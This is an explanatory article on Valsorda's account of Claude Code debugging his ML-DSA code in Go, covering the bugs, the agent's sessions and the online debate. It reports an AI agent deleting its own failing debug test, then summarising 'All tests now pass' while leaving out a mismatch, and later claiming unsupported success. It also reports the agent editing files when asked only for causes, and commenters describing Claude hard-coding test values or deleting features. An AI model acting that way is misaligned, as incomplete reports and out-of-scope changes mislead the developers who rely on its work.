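# Filippo Valsorda's post on debugging low-level cryptography with Claude Code

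## What was Valsorda building when the bug appeared?

In the last week of October 2025, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography code, wrote a new implementation of ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. By Thursday evening the code could produce correct signatures, but Verify, the function that checks them, rejected every one. Valsorda looked for the cause for half an hour, gave up, and on a whim tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found the cause in about five minutes. *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*, Valsorda's post of 1 November 2025, reports that the agent then found two earlier bugs in the same code, which Valsorda had already fixed by hand.

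### The maintainer and the agent

Go's standard library ships with the language, so a mistake in its cryptography affects many programs at once. Valsorda has maintained that code since 2018, according to Geomys, Valsorda's firm. Valsorda first did this work at Google, leading the Go Security team, after working on the cryptography team at the internet company Cloudflare. In *Geomys, a blueprint for a sustainable open source maintenance firm*, Valsorda describes leaving Google in 2022, becoming a full-time independent maintainer a year later, and then founding a small firm of maintainers. Companies pay Geomys a fixed monthly retainer to look after Go projects they depend on, and can put questions to the maintainers. Valsorda writes in *Maintainers of Last Resort* that Geomys makes up two thirds of the maintainers of Go's standard cryptography. So an expert spent the failed half hour on the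 bug, though Valsorda reports being exhausted at the time.

Anthropic's *Overview* of Claude Code describes a tool that reads a codebase, edits its files and runs commands. Running commands matters most for debugging, because the agent can run a failing test, change something and run the test again without a person in between. Valsorda used version 2.0.28 with Anthropic's model Opus 4.1 and no system prompt, so the model had no standing instructions beyond his request. He discloses that his subscription was a gift from Anthropic, which had offered some open source maintainers a few months of its Claude Max plan, and says the company never asked for or suggested a public write-up.

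### Why ML-DSA exists

A digital signature lets anyone who holds a public key check that the owner of the matching secret key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. The schemes in common use are secure only if it is hard to factor large numbers or to solve a related problem, the discrete logarithm. A large enough quantum computer would solve both. NIST, the US standards body, therefore began a search in 2016 for algorithms that would resist attacks from such a machine, according to its *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024). It received 82 candidates and, after three rounds of evaluation, picked four to standardise first.

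One of the four was Dilithium. According to *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, it was submitted in 2017 and selected in 2022. NIST published a modified version, ML-DSA, as the standard FIPS 204 on 13 August 2024. The standard was fourteen months old when Valsorda began implementing it. By 2026, he considered the risk of a code-breaking quantum computer within a few years high enough to settle the argument in favor of switching.

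The mathematics of ML-DSA is somewhat less forbidding than its reputation. The algorithm works with polynomials, but each one is just an array of 256 whole numbers, its coefficients, as Valsorda explains in *Enough Polynomials and Linear Algebra to Implement Kyber*, a guide for programmers that gained an appendix on ML-DSA that same October. All arithmetic on the coefficients is modulo 8,380,417, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by that number.

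### How Sign makes a signature

The secret key contains two lists of polynomials, s1 and s2, with very small coefficients (between −2 and 2 in ML-DSA-44, the smallest of the standard's three parameter sets). The public key supplies a matrix A of random-looking polynomials and most of the result of the sum

t = A·s1 + s2.

The public key contains most of t, leaving off the lowest 13 bits of each coefficient to save space. The part it keeps is called t1 and the part it drops is called t0, so t = 8,192·t1 + t0. Anyone can see A and t1, but no known method can recover the secret lists from them in a feasible time.

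Sign, the function that uses the secret key, follows a pattern of commitment, challenge and response. The signer first draws a random list y with moderately small coefficients, computes w = A·y, and rounds every coefficient of w coarsely. The rounded list is w1, and it is the commitment. If a verifier were present, the verifier would now reply with a random challenge. A signature has to work without one, so the signer hashes w1 together with a digest of the message and derives the challenge c from the hash. This keeps the signer honest, since nobody can predict the hash before settling on w1. The response is

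z = y + c·s1,

and the signature consists of the hash, z and some extra data called the hint. It does not include w1 itself. The verifier has to work that out again.

The coarse rounding is where the Verify bug lives, so it deserves exact numbers. In ML-DSA-44 the rounding step is 190,464. To find the *high bits* of a coefficient, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and note which multiple that was. Take the coefficient 5,000,000:

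5,000,000 = 26 × 190,464 + 47,936.

Its high bits are 26, and the remainder of 47,936 is discarded. Every coefficient from 4,856,833 to 5,047,296 has the same high bits. The step divides 8,380,416 exactly 44 times, and coefficients within half a step of the top wrap round to 0, so high bits always range from 0 to 43. (The 44 in the scheme's name refers to the dimensions of A, a 4-by-4 matrix.) Since w has 1,024 coefficients, w1 has 1,024 of these values.

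The response z is y shifted by an amount that depends on the secret s1, and an observer who collected enough responses could detect the shift. Sign therefore checks whether z and the remainders from rounding stay inside a safe range. If they do not, it discards the candidate and starts again with a fresh y. This is the *rejection loop*, also called Fiat-Shamir with aborts. ML-DSA-44 needs 4.25 rounds on average, but the number varies widely between messages. On 2 November, Valsorda (2025) posted benchmarks on Bluesky in which signing times varied by 74 percent and verification times by 1 percent. NIST calculates that a correct implementation has at most about a 1 in 2^256 chance of needing more than 814 rounds, so a Sign that never finishes has a bug.

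### How Verify checks it

Verify has the public key, the message and the signature. FIPS 204 sets out its work in this order:

1. Derive the challenge c from the hash in the signature.
2. Compute an approximation of w, namely w′ = A·z − c·t1·8,192.
3. Apply the hint to w′, which gives w1.
4. Encode w1 as a string of bytes, at six bits per value in ML-DSA-44, or 768 bytes in all.
5. Hash that string with the digest of the message and compare the result with the hash in the signature.

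Verify also confirms that the coefficients of z are small enough. It accepts the signature only if both checks succeed.

Step 2 looks like magic until one substitutes the definitions of z and t. The large terms that contain s1 cancel, and what is left is

w′ = w − c·s2 + c·t0.

So the verifier recovers w plus two errors. The first, c·s2, is tiny. It shifts each coefficient by at most 78, because c has only 39 nonzero coefficients, each 1 or −1. The second comes from the bits that the public key leaves off and can be much larger, although Sign discards any candidate in which it reaches half a rounding step. An error below that limit usually leaves the high bits unchanged, but near a boundary it can raise or lower them by one.

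The hint repairs those cases. Suppose the signer's coefficient was 5,047,000, with high bits 26, and the verifier gets 5,048,000, which is just across the boundary and rounds to 27 with a remainder of −94,528. The signer has t0, so it can compute this in advance and set the hint for that coefficient to 1. Verify then moves one step in the direction of the remainder, here downwards, and gets 26 again. Step 3 therefore outputs the same list of values between 0 and 43 that the signer hashed.

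One more technique, *Montgomery form*, appears only in the code. Multiplying modulo 8,380,417 normally requires a slow division each time. Fast implementations avoid this by storing each number multiplied by 2^32 and reduced modulo 8,380,417, so 1 is stored as 4,193,792. Valsorda warns in the programmers' guide that values inside and outside the Montgomery domain use the same data structure but mean different things, and recommends separate types for a similar pair of representations elsewhere in the scheme. Without separate types, the compiler won't report an error when a programmer mixes them up.

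### Four days in October

Early on Sunday 26 October, Valsorda announced the new appendix on Bluesky and said he might stream an ML-DSA implementation the next day. He went ahead with the stream, and the coding took four days. By the end of Monday the 27th, he had written Sign, but its tests failed.

Those tests relied on *test vectors*, published inputs with known correct outputs. For a signature scheme, they are about the best evidence of correctness a programmer can get without much effort, because code that reproduces a published signature byte for byte is unlikely to be wrong. But the vectors can contain errors. By 3 November Valsorda had reported faulty ML-DSA vectors from NIST, as well as a gap in the coverage of Wycheproof, a widely used collection of cryptographic tests.

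Sign had two bugs. The first was that the stored values for 1 and −1 in Montgomery form were wrong, which made the rejection loop run forever. Valsorda found it after "maybe an hour or two" of printing intermediate values and guessing. The second was a value of 32 bits where the scheme needs 32 bytes. It was easier because the faulty signatures matched the test vector for exactly four bytes and then came out at the wrong length. According to the post, he fixed both in the couple of evenings after Monday. But his relieved Bluesky message about the endless loop is timestamped 12:33 on Thursday the 30th, with no time zone. Either he posted it some hours late or the last stretch was busier than the post suggests. In the same message, he blames Python for the bad constants and talks of going back through the livestream recording to see how they came about.

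Valsorda finished Verify on Thursday evening, and the test run printed "invalid signature" three times. That message gives very little help in locating a bug, because the final step compares two hashes, and a hash changes completely when any part of its input does. One wrong value among the 1,024 in w1 produces the same failure as a thousand, so the programmer has to go back through the intermediate values and find the first bad one. The signatures matched the test vector, which ruled out a bug in Sign, and a spot check showed that Verify's w1 differed from the signer's, so the fault was somewhere before the final hash. Valsorda did not find the cause in that half hour, which was that Verify took the high bits twice.

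Valsorda calls ML-DSA complex and relatively novel in the post, but "very simple to implement" in *Production ML-DSA Verification in 350 Lines of Python* (2026), where the verification proper takes up 80 of the 350 lines. Both descriptions can be fair. Each step is short and the arithmetic is modest, but the steps pass along arrays of numbers that all look alike, and the only pass-or-fail result comes at the very end. There is little code to search, but a bug in it is hard to locate, which matters when judging what the agent did.

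Valsorda had planned to sleep on the bug but instead started Claude Code, mostly expecting it to flail, and turned to reading email. The next day, Friday 31 October, Valsorda posted on GitHub the transcript of a further session, in which the agent worked on the old signing code with the constants bug put back (FiloSottile, 2025). On Saturday 1 November, Valsorda wrote on Bluesky that a newsletter about the episode was coming, trusting, with evident irony, that everyone would be "very normal" about it. The newsletter went out a little over an hour later. The implementation has since moved out of Go's internal directories, and the documentation page Go's *mldsa* (2026) lists ML-DSA as a public package in a release candidate of Go 1.27 dated 7 July 2026.

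## What did Claude Code find, and what did it get wrong?

Valsorda's prompt for the Verify bug was a few sentences long and contained typos. He told the agent that verification rejected every signature even though the signatures matched the test vector. He gave it the test command and the code directory, and asked for potential causes. He then added the word "ultrathink", which makes Claude Code reason for longer before it acts, and ended with the clue that w1 in Verify differed from w1 in Sign.

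### High bits of high bits

Valsorda published the log of this session under the GitHub name FiloSottile (2025). The agent listed the five files in the directory and read two of them, one with 693 lines for the scheme and one with 595 lines for the underlying arithmetic. It then tried to run a test under a name it had guessed. No such test existed, so Go ran nothing and reported a pass. The agent looked up the real names, ran the right test, got the same three "invalid signature" lines that Valsorda had got, and read the 135-line test file. It named the cause in its next message, before printing any intermediate values. Valsorda notes in the post that it found the cause as soon as it had loaded the code.

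The cause was that Verify took the high bits of each coefficient twice. Before Sign hashes w1, it takes the high bits of each coefficient of w and packs them into bytes. Valsorda had merged these two steps into one function, w1Encode, and later called it from Verify, where the step that applies the hint already returns high bits.

The earlier coefficient, 5,000,000, has high bits of 26, which is the value Verify holds after applying the hint. The merged function then treats 26 as a full coefficient and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 190,464, which is 0. Every value from 0 to 43 also rounds to 0, since all of them are far smaller than half a rounding step, so Verify hashed 768 bytes of zeros for every signature.

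To check its diagnosis, the agent wrote an 87-line debug test that repeated about half of the verification procedure and printed the first 32 bytes of w1 from each side. The signer's bytes began 24 24 45 in hexadecimal, which unpacks to the high bits 36, 16, 18 and 17. The verifier's were all zero. (The agent's closing summary calls them "mostly zeros", but the arithmetic leaves no room for anything else.)

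Valsorda doesn't mention that the zeros would also have let anyone forge signatures. If Verify always hashes zeros, the hash it expects depends only on the message and the public key, so anyone can compute it. An attacker could put that hash at the front of a signature, set z to zero, and leave the hint empty. The broken Verify, which rejected every genuine signature, would have accepted this forgery for any message. The bug was therefore more serious than its symptom suggested, though the code could hardly have shipped with the test vectors failing.

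The agent fixed the bug by adding a second function, w1EncodeDirect, which packs its input without rounding it first. It changed one line in Verify to call the new function instead of the old one, and the test vectors passed. Valsorda gives the time as a few minutes in the post and five minutes on Bluesky.

Valsorda called the fix "mediocre" and threw it away. The new function repeats about 30 lines of the old one nearly word for word. Both take the same type of argument, so only a comment indicates which one expects rounded values, and a programmer could just as easily make the original mistake again. Valsorda instead reduced w1Encode to the packing step and changed the type of the high bits. In the Go Authors' *Source file src/crypto/internal/fips140/mldsa/mldsa.go* (2025), high bits are plain bytes while full coefficients have their own type, so the compiler rejects one where a function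 requires the other. The change also avoids converting each value into Montgomery form and back.

### The debug test that kept failing

After the test vectors passed, the agent reran its own debug test, which failed because it still called the old function. The agent fixed the call, and the first 32 bytes then matched on both sides, but the test still failed.

The agent added a few lines to find the first difference. It was at byte 45, where the signer had 68 and the verifier had 28, both in hexadecimal. The agent compared the lengths, which were equal. Then it deleted the debug test, ran the remaining tests and wrote a summary with the line "All tests now pass". The remaining tests did pass, but the summary did not mention the mismatch, and the agent never explained it.

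The cause can be guessed from the two bytes, hexadecimal 68 and 28, which differ in a single bit. ML-DSA-44 packs four six-bit values into every three bytes, so byte 45 holds all of the 61st value in w1 and the lowest two bits of the 62nd. The differing bit is the lowest bit of the 62nd value, which is consistent with the verifier's value being exactly one less than the signer's. Hints exist to correct errors of one, so the most likely explanation is that the debug test applied the hint to only one side of its comparison.

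This is an inference, since the log omits 77 of the test's 87 lines, and the evidence doesn't fit it perfectly. An ML-DSA-44 signature that the agent printed in its next session has 61 hints, or about one for every 17 coefficients. If the debug test had ignored hints on one side, the first mismatch should usually have appeared earlier, because a run of 61 matching values would happen about one time in 40.

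Whatever the exact cause, the fault was almost certainly in the debug test, not in Verify. One wrong bit in w1 would have changed the final hash, so Verify could not have accepted the known-good signatures unless it had computed every value correctly. A programmer could reasonably have deleted the test on those grounds, but the agent gave no reason for deleting it. The agent had also treated the test's earlier failure as confirmation, but a test that fails on correct code would have failed before the fix in any case, so only the printed zeros were evidence.

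### The constants bug

Valsorda already knew the answers for the other two sessions. To see whether the agent could also find the two bugs in Sign, Valsorda restored the old version of the code and started a fresh session. In the prompt, Valsorda wrote that the tests seemed to run forever, probably because the rejection loop rejected every candidate, and asked the agent to find out why and get the tests to pass.

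The wrong value for 1 led to the endless loop through the challenge c, whose 39 nonzero coefficients should all be 1 or −1. In the file of field arithmetic by the Go Authors (2025), the function that builds c fills in those coefficients from two stored constants, both in Montgomery form. The constant for 1 should be 4,193,792, but in the old code it was 34, which is the Montgomery form of 4,484,289. As a result, every 1 in the challenge became 4,484,289, and every −1 became −4,484,289.

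The transcript of this session, also published by FiloSottile, has the resulting numbers for one coefficient:

- The first coefficient of y was 84,225, which is fine.
- The matching coefficient of c·s1 should have been 11. It was 11 × 4,484,289 instead, or 7,425,094 modulo 8,380,417.
- Their sum, the first coefficient of z, should have been 84,236. It came out equivalent to −871,098.

Sign accepts z only if all 1,024 of its coefficients are smaller than 130,994 in absolute value, a range that covers about 3 percent of the possible values. With the challenge inflated like this, that would practically never happen, so Sign kept drawing a new y and starting over.

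The number 34 probably comes from the Python that Valsorda blamed for the bad constants. The multiplier in Montgomery form is 2 to the power of 32, but the caret in Python means bitwise exclusive or, so typing 2^32 gives 34. The same mistake would explain the bad constant for −1, which was 8,380,383 (8,380,417 minus 34). Neither Valsorda nor the agent gives this explanation, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

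This time the agent did not find the cause by reading the code. It ran the test with a ten-second limit, confirmed that it hung inside Sign, and added a counter that stopped the loop after 1,000 rounds. Then it added print statements at all four places where Sign can reject a candidate, but it wrote them as comments at first, so they printed nothing until it uncommented them. Every rejection came from the size check on z.

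The agent next printed some of the numbers behind z without converting them from Montgomery form, so they looked meaningless. One of them was 374, which is 11 × 34, so someone who knew to divide it could already have found the answer. A few steps later, the agent corrected this by converting the values. It calculated that no coefficient of c·s1 should exceed about 78 and concluded that the error was in this product rather than in y.

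Several possible causes remained. The agent looked at how the code generates s1, how it multiplies polynomials and how it converts them back afterwards. It came across the constant 34, but a comment in the source described it as 1 in the Montgomery domain, and the agent accepted that. It then briefly suspected the step that processes the challenge. Next it wrote a 37-line program to check another constant, 16,382, which was correct. It found the error only when it printed the challenge itself and converted 34 back to an ordinary number, which gave 4,484,289 instead of 1. A second small program confirmed the error, and the agent replaced both constants with the values that Go's published code has today.

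Valsorda found this process very similar to the hour or two of manual printing and guessing that the same bug had taken before. He says the agent definitely took less time but doesn't give a figure.

The fix was correct, but the agent stopped too early. Sign now finished but produced a wrong signature, because the length bug was still in the code. Although the prompt had asked for passing tests, the agent remarked that there might be "other issues with the constants", removed its two helper programs, ran the tests once more and wrote a summary announcing success.

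Unlike the summary of the Verify session, this one mentions that a mismatch remained, but two of its other claims are unsupported. One is that the loop now accepts valid signatures, even though the only signature that could be checked against the test vector was wrong. The other is that the passing arithmetic tests confirm the new constants, but those tests exercise addition and subtraction functions that don't use the constants. Better evidence for the constants was that the loop now ended and the first four bytes of the signature were correct.

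### The length bug

Those four bytes were the main symptom of the remaining bug. Valsorda opened a new session for it because he assumed that a context full of wrong constants would hinder the search for an unrelated bug more than help it. In his third prompt, which was the vaguest, he said that signing was finished but its output didn't match the test vector, and asked the agent to figure out what was going on.

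Valsorda does not name the value that was 32 bits long instead of 32 bytes, but it must be the challenge hash, which Sign places at the start of the signature. The hash function can produce output of any length, and a short output is the beginning of a longer one, so the first four bytes were correct. The other 28 were missing, which put the rest of the signature 28 bytes too early.

The bug also did something less visible. Sign derives the challenge c from this hash, and 4 bytes of hash lead to a different challenge than 32 bytes do. The failed test at the end of the second session had already printed enough to show both effects, because it listed the faulty signature beside the expected one:

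| | Faulty signature | Expected signature |
|---|---|---|
| First four bytes | e11d2477 | e11d2477 |
| Where z begins | after byte 4 | after byte 32 |
| First coefficient of z, decoded | 94,336 | 94,340 |
| Second coefficient of z, decoded | 50,141 | 50,150 |

The decoded coefficients are almost right. Since z is y plus c·s1, and c·s1 is always small, errors of 4 and 9 mean that y was correct and the challenge, c, was wrong. Anyone who saw these numbers would be close to the answer. But the test printed raw hexadecimal, in which the two signatures look unrelated from the fifth byte on.

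Claude Code went down a couple of wrong paths and thought for quite a bit longer than before, but it found the bug, which Valsorda had not expected. This had been the easier of the two bugs in Sign to debug by hand. He guesses that the large random-looking outputs "did not play well with its attention", the mechanism by which a language model relates one part of its input to another.

The second transcript gives some support for this. The failing test printed whole signatures, and the output was so long that 31,390 characters were cut from the middle.

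Another possible explanation is that the prompts differed. Valsorda had told the agent that w1 was wrong in the Verify bug, and that the rejection loop was probably the cause of the constants bug. He gave it no such hint for the length bug. That prompt left out the four matching bytes and the difference in length, the two observations that had made the bug easy for him. One run per bug isn't enough to tell which of these mattered more.

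The proposed fix was again incomplete. A Go buffer has a length, which is the number of bytes in use, and a capacity, which is the number of bytes set aside for it. A programmer can set both when creating the buffer, and the capacity must be at least as large as the length. In the finished Go code, the challenge hash's length is 32, 48 or 64 bytes, depending on the parameter set, but its capacity is always 64. The agent corrected the length and left the capacity unchanged. Valsorda didn't mind, because he had only wanted to locate the bug and would usually throw away such a fix and rewrite it.

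## Was Valsorda right that such help need not be trusted?

Valsorda is indifferent to the quality of the agent's fixes because, he argues, there is "no need to trust the LLM or review its output" whenever the agent only points to the bug and the programmer then reasons about it and writes the fix. He says this help saves an hour or two.

Valsorda's claim is strong on safety but weaker on time. If the agent names the wrong place, the programmer looks there, finds nothing wrong and carries on, and no code from a language model gets into Go's library. The programmer does review the agent's answer by reasoning about the place it named, but doesn't have to check generated code line by line. A wrong answer still takes time, because somebody has to follow it up before finding out that it is wrong.

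The result surprised Valsorda, who takes this as a sign of still lacking a good intuition for when to use AI tools. Valsorda adds that someone more familiar with them might have seen at once that a well-scoped problem with failing tests would suit an agent. Valsorda also speculates that Anthropic may have given away the Claude Max subscription to get maintainers hooked before the free months ran out, in the hope of a post like Valsorda's, or just to be nice.

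### The reception

Valsorda expected some hostility and complained on Bluesky, a few hours before publishing the newsletter, that AI had turned "my community first pro-copyright and now pro-defamation law". The newsletter ends with a photograph of a cat for readers who see AI as something to hate or love rather than as a tool. After publication, Valsorda described the newsletter on Bluesky as a small case study of useful AI tasks that don't involve generating code that needs review.

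Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, picked up the same point that day and suggested that using agents this way could be an entry point for sceptics who would never let a model write their code. The user Bogdanp submitted the post to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Frontpage, a mirror of the site, showed 330 points and 163 comments after 16 hours. The post had 400 points after about a day.

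Willison repeated the suggestion there under the handle simonw, adding that sceptics could try it without feeling that they were cheating or ripping off the people whose code was in the training data. NoraCodes replied that they would still be doing that, because the model is the same whatever they use it for. Willison conceded that the models were built in the same way, and said only that it feels less like ripping off work when the model helps you understand your own code. That gives people who object to the training itself no reason to change their minds.

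Other readers suspected the post was marketing. pton_xd quoted the disclosure about Claude Max and said that Anthropic's advertisements had recently made up nearly a quarter of the sponsored posts in one Instagram feed. Another commenter pointed out that Instagram shows more of whatever a user lingers on, so the feed is weak evidence of Anthropic's advertising budget.

The gift is a reason to discount Valsorda's enthusiasm, but not the technical account, because Valsorda published the log and anyone can follow the arithmetic. Published accounts can also give a skewed picture without any bad faith. If a company gives an agent to enough capable maintainers, a few will have a striking success and write about it unprompted, while those whose agent got nowhere in ten minutes mostly won't write anything. In a later reply on Hacker News, bontaq wrote that many people post only their positive experiences,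 partly because criticising AI had become mildly dangerous for a career.

### Keeping the agent's code out

Valsorda did not keep the agent's fix, which added a whole new function to a cryptography implementation. One commenter, cluckindan, misread this and called the article very bad advice, an objection that would have been reasonable if Valsorda had kept the function. Another, thadt, replied that Valsorda had used the agent only to find the bug, and considered this a rather conservative use of a language model. OneDeuxTriSeiGo compared the agent to a gas detector, which can locate a leak but cannot repair it.

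These replies don't resolve sciencejerk's related worry that people who don't understand cryptography would take the post as encouragement to deploy implementations written by a model. Valsorda's argument doesn't support doing that, since it depends on a programmer who understands the code and fixes it, but a reader who remembers only the headline could still think it does.

The argument also covers only the agent's answer, not what the agent does on the programmer's machine. In the log Valsorda published as FiloSottile, the agent edited the source file although the prompt had asked only for potential causes, and it later deleted a file, though only its own debug test. imiric refused to let such tools run commands at all, partly for security and privacy but mostly out of distrust. imiric argued that a deleted file or damaged code repository is much harder to fix than a bad answer in a chat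 window, which is easy to discard.

cmrdporcupine suggested running the agent in a container or a virtual machine, which would limit the damage to whatever the programmer puts inside. That is a sensible precaution, and the reason to take it is precisely that one does not trust the agent. Valsorda's claim should therefore be read narrowly. The programmer need not trust the diagnosis, but an agent with access to the whole machine is getting a good deal of trust of another sort.

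### What a wrong answer costs

The sharpest disagreement in the thread was about time. spacechild1 wrote that language models regularly produce completely bogus explanations, which can waste the same hour or two that Valsorda hoped to save. When another commenter pointed out that Valsorda had meant to do the reasoning personally, spacechild1 gave an example. A model had looked at a strange backtrace, the list of function calls in progress when a program fails, and had named a source for the problem. The explanation sounded reasonable, and spacechild1 spent one to two hours on it before discovering that it was a red herring. Without the model, spacechild1 would never have gone down that road. (On many other occasions, spacechild1 added, the model had pointed to the actual bug.)

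Willison's experience was quite different. He reported that the agent correctly identified the source of the bug in a few sentences about 80 percent of the time, and that when it was wrong, it took perhaps a minute or two to see that.

Both accounts can be accurate, because the help pays whenever

hit rate × time saved by a hit > miss rate × time lost to a miss.

Suppose a hit saves an hour, the low end of Valsorda's range. The favourable column below uses Willison's figures. The unfavourable column uses the middle of spacechild1's range for the time lost and an invented hit rate of 30 percent.

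| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 30% |
| Time saved by a hit | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Time lost to a miss | 2 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Average result per bug | 48 minutes gained | 45 minutes lost |
| Hit rate needed to break even | 3% | 60% |

The last row matters most. If the programmer can dismiss a wrong answer in two minutes, asking the agent is worthwhile even if it is wrong 19 times out of 20. If dismissing a wrong answer takes an hour and a half, the agent has to be right most of the time, and the programmer is then relying on it in the way Valsorda says is unnecessary.

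Valsorda was right about the Verify bug, more because of the bug than because of the agent. The agent's explanation was specific enough to check by reading two functions, and the test took about two seconds to run. Valsorda read email while the agent worked, so he lost little time waiting. A plausible explanation of a backtrace may not be so quick to check. teaearlgraycold argued that the help has negative value when judging an answer is harder than searching for the bug yourself, and complained that it is really hard to know beforehand which will be harder. Valsorda also said he lacked an intuition for this.

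An agent's success rate depends on which bugs people give it. dns_snek, who asks only when stumped and gets many false explanations, guessed that Willison hands over most bugs, including easy ones. That would explain much of the difference in their results. Valsorda's case looks more like dns_snek's, since he gave the agent the Verify bug only after he had given up on it.

The time saved is also hard to estimate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open source developers working on their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their completion time by 20 percent but, as Willison recounts, AI had increased it by 19 percent. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is no guide to how agents perform now, but the misjudgement is still relevant because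 it concerns how people estimate their own time. Valsorda can judge the time saved on the constants bug better than those developers could, because he had already found it by hand. Nobody knows how long he would have taken to find the Verify bug after a night's sleep.

### What three out of three supports

Valsorda calls the agent's three one-shot hits out of three, with no help, extremely impressive, but three bugs are too few to measure its success rate well. An agent with a true success rate of 37 percent would still succeed three times in a row about one time in 20 (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). That makes 37 percent the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the success rate, so the result cannot rule out an agent that fails more often than it succeeds.

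Even that bound assumes that the three trials were independent and that the bugs were typical of those a programmer meets. But all three bugs came from one programmer's implementation of one algorithm in a single week. Valsorda also tried Claude Code on the second and third only after the first trial had gone well, and he might never have written the post if it had gone badly.

"No help" is also generous, since two of the three prompts contained clues. In its opening message in the Verify session, the agent called Valsorda's remark about w1 "likely a key clue". Valsorda also counts the second session as a success although it left the tests failing, which is fair if the job is to find bugs. Scoring the sessions by what the prompts asked for would give two successes out of three and reduce the lower bound to about 14 percent.

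Thorrez raised another possibility, that the agent looked up the fixes for the two bugs in Sign. Valsorda had restored an old version of the code for those bugs, so the later fixes may have been in the repository's history, where AI agents have been known to look up answers. The agent can't have done this for the Verify bug, which nobody had fixed yet. A lookup is also hard to reconcile with the agent's long detour before it found the constants bug. The wrong paths it took on the length bug make a simple lookup unlikely there too, but don't rule it out.

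Still, these three successes are decent evidence that, at least on similar bugs, Claude Code meets the 3 percent hit rate a programmer needs to break even when a miss wastes two minutes. They don't establish the 60 percent needed when a miss wastes an hour and a half.

### Easy bugs and an expert user

How far the result applies to other bugs depends partly on how hard these ones were. Willison called them gnarly, but the commenter delusional disagreed. tptacek asked whether they really weren't, and nmadden replied that deterministic, fully reproducible bugs are the easiest kind. didibus called the task basically the ideal scenario for a coding agent because it is pure logic that anyone can verify by running tests.

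This point has some merit. A reproducible bug lets the agent test one guess after another, and each failure rules something out. That is much harder with concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which simultaneous operations run. majormajor found language models quite good at bugs in algorithms but much less good at concurrency, where they respond to every correction with another plausible but wrong idea.

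But a bug can be reproducible and still hard to locate, as the Verify bug and the constants bug were. Bugs in Nmadden's class are easy in the sense that a patient search will eventually find them, and an agent can search patiently. lordnacho similarly described Claude as working through a list of standard questions ("Are you using the data you think you're using?") for longer than a person would. Other commenters, however, reported that Claude had tried to give up, and one got it going again with encouragement.

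Other readers, including rvz, doubted that the result would carry over to people who aren't cryptographers. Tptacek replied that the post applies only to people already building a low-level implementation. That is true, but it narrows Valsorda's claim more than it defends it. Imiric argued in more detail that an expert quickly spots an inaccurate answer, but that a confident tone can mislead anyone else into hours of troubleshooting without knowing whether the mistake is their own or the model's.

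XenophileJKO, who advises trying AI first on nearly everything, had assumed that most Hacker News readers would be experts in their own work. fn-mote answered that nobody is an expert in everything they touch, and described losing an hour to a model's almost-right advice on configuring a text editor, when it would have been better to turn to the manual after ten minutes. XenophileJKO replied that technical leads constantly review work outside their expertise and learn where to double-check. That is a fair description, but such reviewing is easier when the colleagues have earned some trust, and Valsorda's argument is supposed to work without any.

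Expertise mostly reduces the time lost when Claude Code is wrong. Valsorda would probably have dismissed a wrong theory about w1 in a minute or two. A newcomer to ML-DSA who didn't know that the hint step already returns high bits might have struggled to confirm even the right theory by reading the code, although the test vectors would have shown whether a fix worked. Expertise also improved the prompt, because his remark about w1 drew on knowing which intermediate value to compare.

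This is why the worry about losing skill bears directly on the argument. ori_b asked how programmers will keep their debugging skills if they debug only when the model fails. ulrikrasmussen added that hunting bugs is among the most rewarding parts of the job, and that years of it let programmers spot a likely fault at a glance. Wowfunhappy, who uses the tools, reported feeling those skills slip.

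Klathmon asked why anyone needs to maintain a skill that a model can handle, and compared it to leaving arithmetic to calculators. The comparison works if the model is as reliable as a calculator. Valsorda argues for using a less reliable tool, and his argument depends on the programmer being able to tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. A programmer who gradually lost that ability would have to start trusting the agent. That risk is negligible for one bug after four days of writing the code by hand, but it might not be if the programmer used the agent this way for ten years. Nobody in the thread had evidence either way.

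### An agent that starts by itself

Valsorda ends the post by wishing for tools that look less like a chat or an autocomplete. An agent could start looking for the cause every time tests fail, and would notify the programmer only if it found the cause before they did. He illustrates this with Clippy, the animated paperclip from Microsoft Office, explaining the Verify bug in a speech bubble.

delaminator replied that this was already possible with a Git hook, a script that the version control system Git runs automatically at set moments, such as just before a programmer uploads changes. The script would run the tests and, if one failed, start Claude Code with a one-line prompt naming the test and the directory to search.

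A hook can start the agent, but Valsorda also wanted it to report only when it had the answer. That is harder, because an agent often can't detect that its answer is wrong. rtpg has already found that agents raise irrelevant points, and that junior engineers who act on them create busywork. An agent that runs automatically could raise such points after every failed test.

One obvious filter would be to let the agent try its fix on a copy of the code, and to notify the programmer only if the tests then pass. On Valsorda's three bugs, this filter would have made one mistake. It would have withheld the agent's correct diagnosis of the constants bug, because the length bug was still making the tests fail.

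The filter could also let bad answers through. nikanj reported that Claude tends to fix a failing test by hard-coding the expected value, and that it had recently fixed a crash by deleting the feature that crashed. Both changes would pass the filter. But a programmer who opened the proposed change would probably notice a missing feature within seconds, and one who follows Valsorda's practice of discarding the fix would never ship it. A wrongly suppressed message does even less harm, since the programmer just debugs by hand as before.

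## What changes when no failing test confirms the bug?

All three of Valsorda's bugs made tests fail, so he knew something was wrong before he asked Claude Code about it, and he could confirm a diagnosis by fixing the code and rerunning the tests. When a bug doesn't make any test fail, nobody knows to look for it. If an agent reports one anyway, rerunning the same tests after a fix can't confirm the report, because they passed before the fix too.

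### Signing bugs that pass

Some of the worst bugs in ML-DSA don't make tests fail. In June 2026 Bernstein showed that small mistakes in signing code can expose the secret key while the signatures still work with other libraries and pass typical tests. The mistakes affect y, the random list that hides the secret s1 in z = y + c·s1. If y is less random than it should be, the published signatures leak s1. Verify can't detect this, because y is not one of its inputs and its equation holds for any y of the right size.

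Bernstein built demonstrations for two such slips. Each demonstration reads a public key and a few signatures, recovers enough of the secret key in about a second on one laptop core, and forges signatures on any message. Bernstein ran the first on 50 random keys, and it broke all of them.

The Dilithium team made this kind of mistake in 2017, in both implementations it submitted to NIST. The submission included known answers for testing, but the faster implementation had started as a copy of the reference version, so both produced the same wrong signatures.

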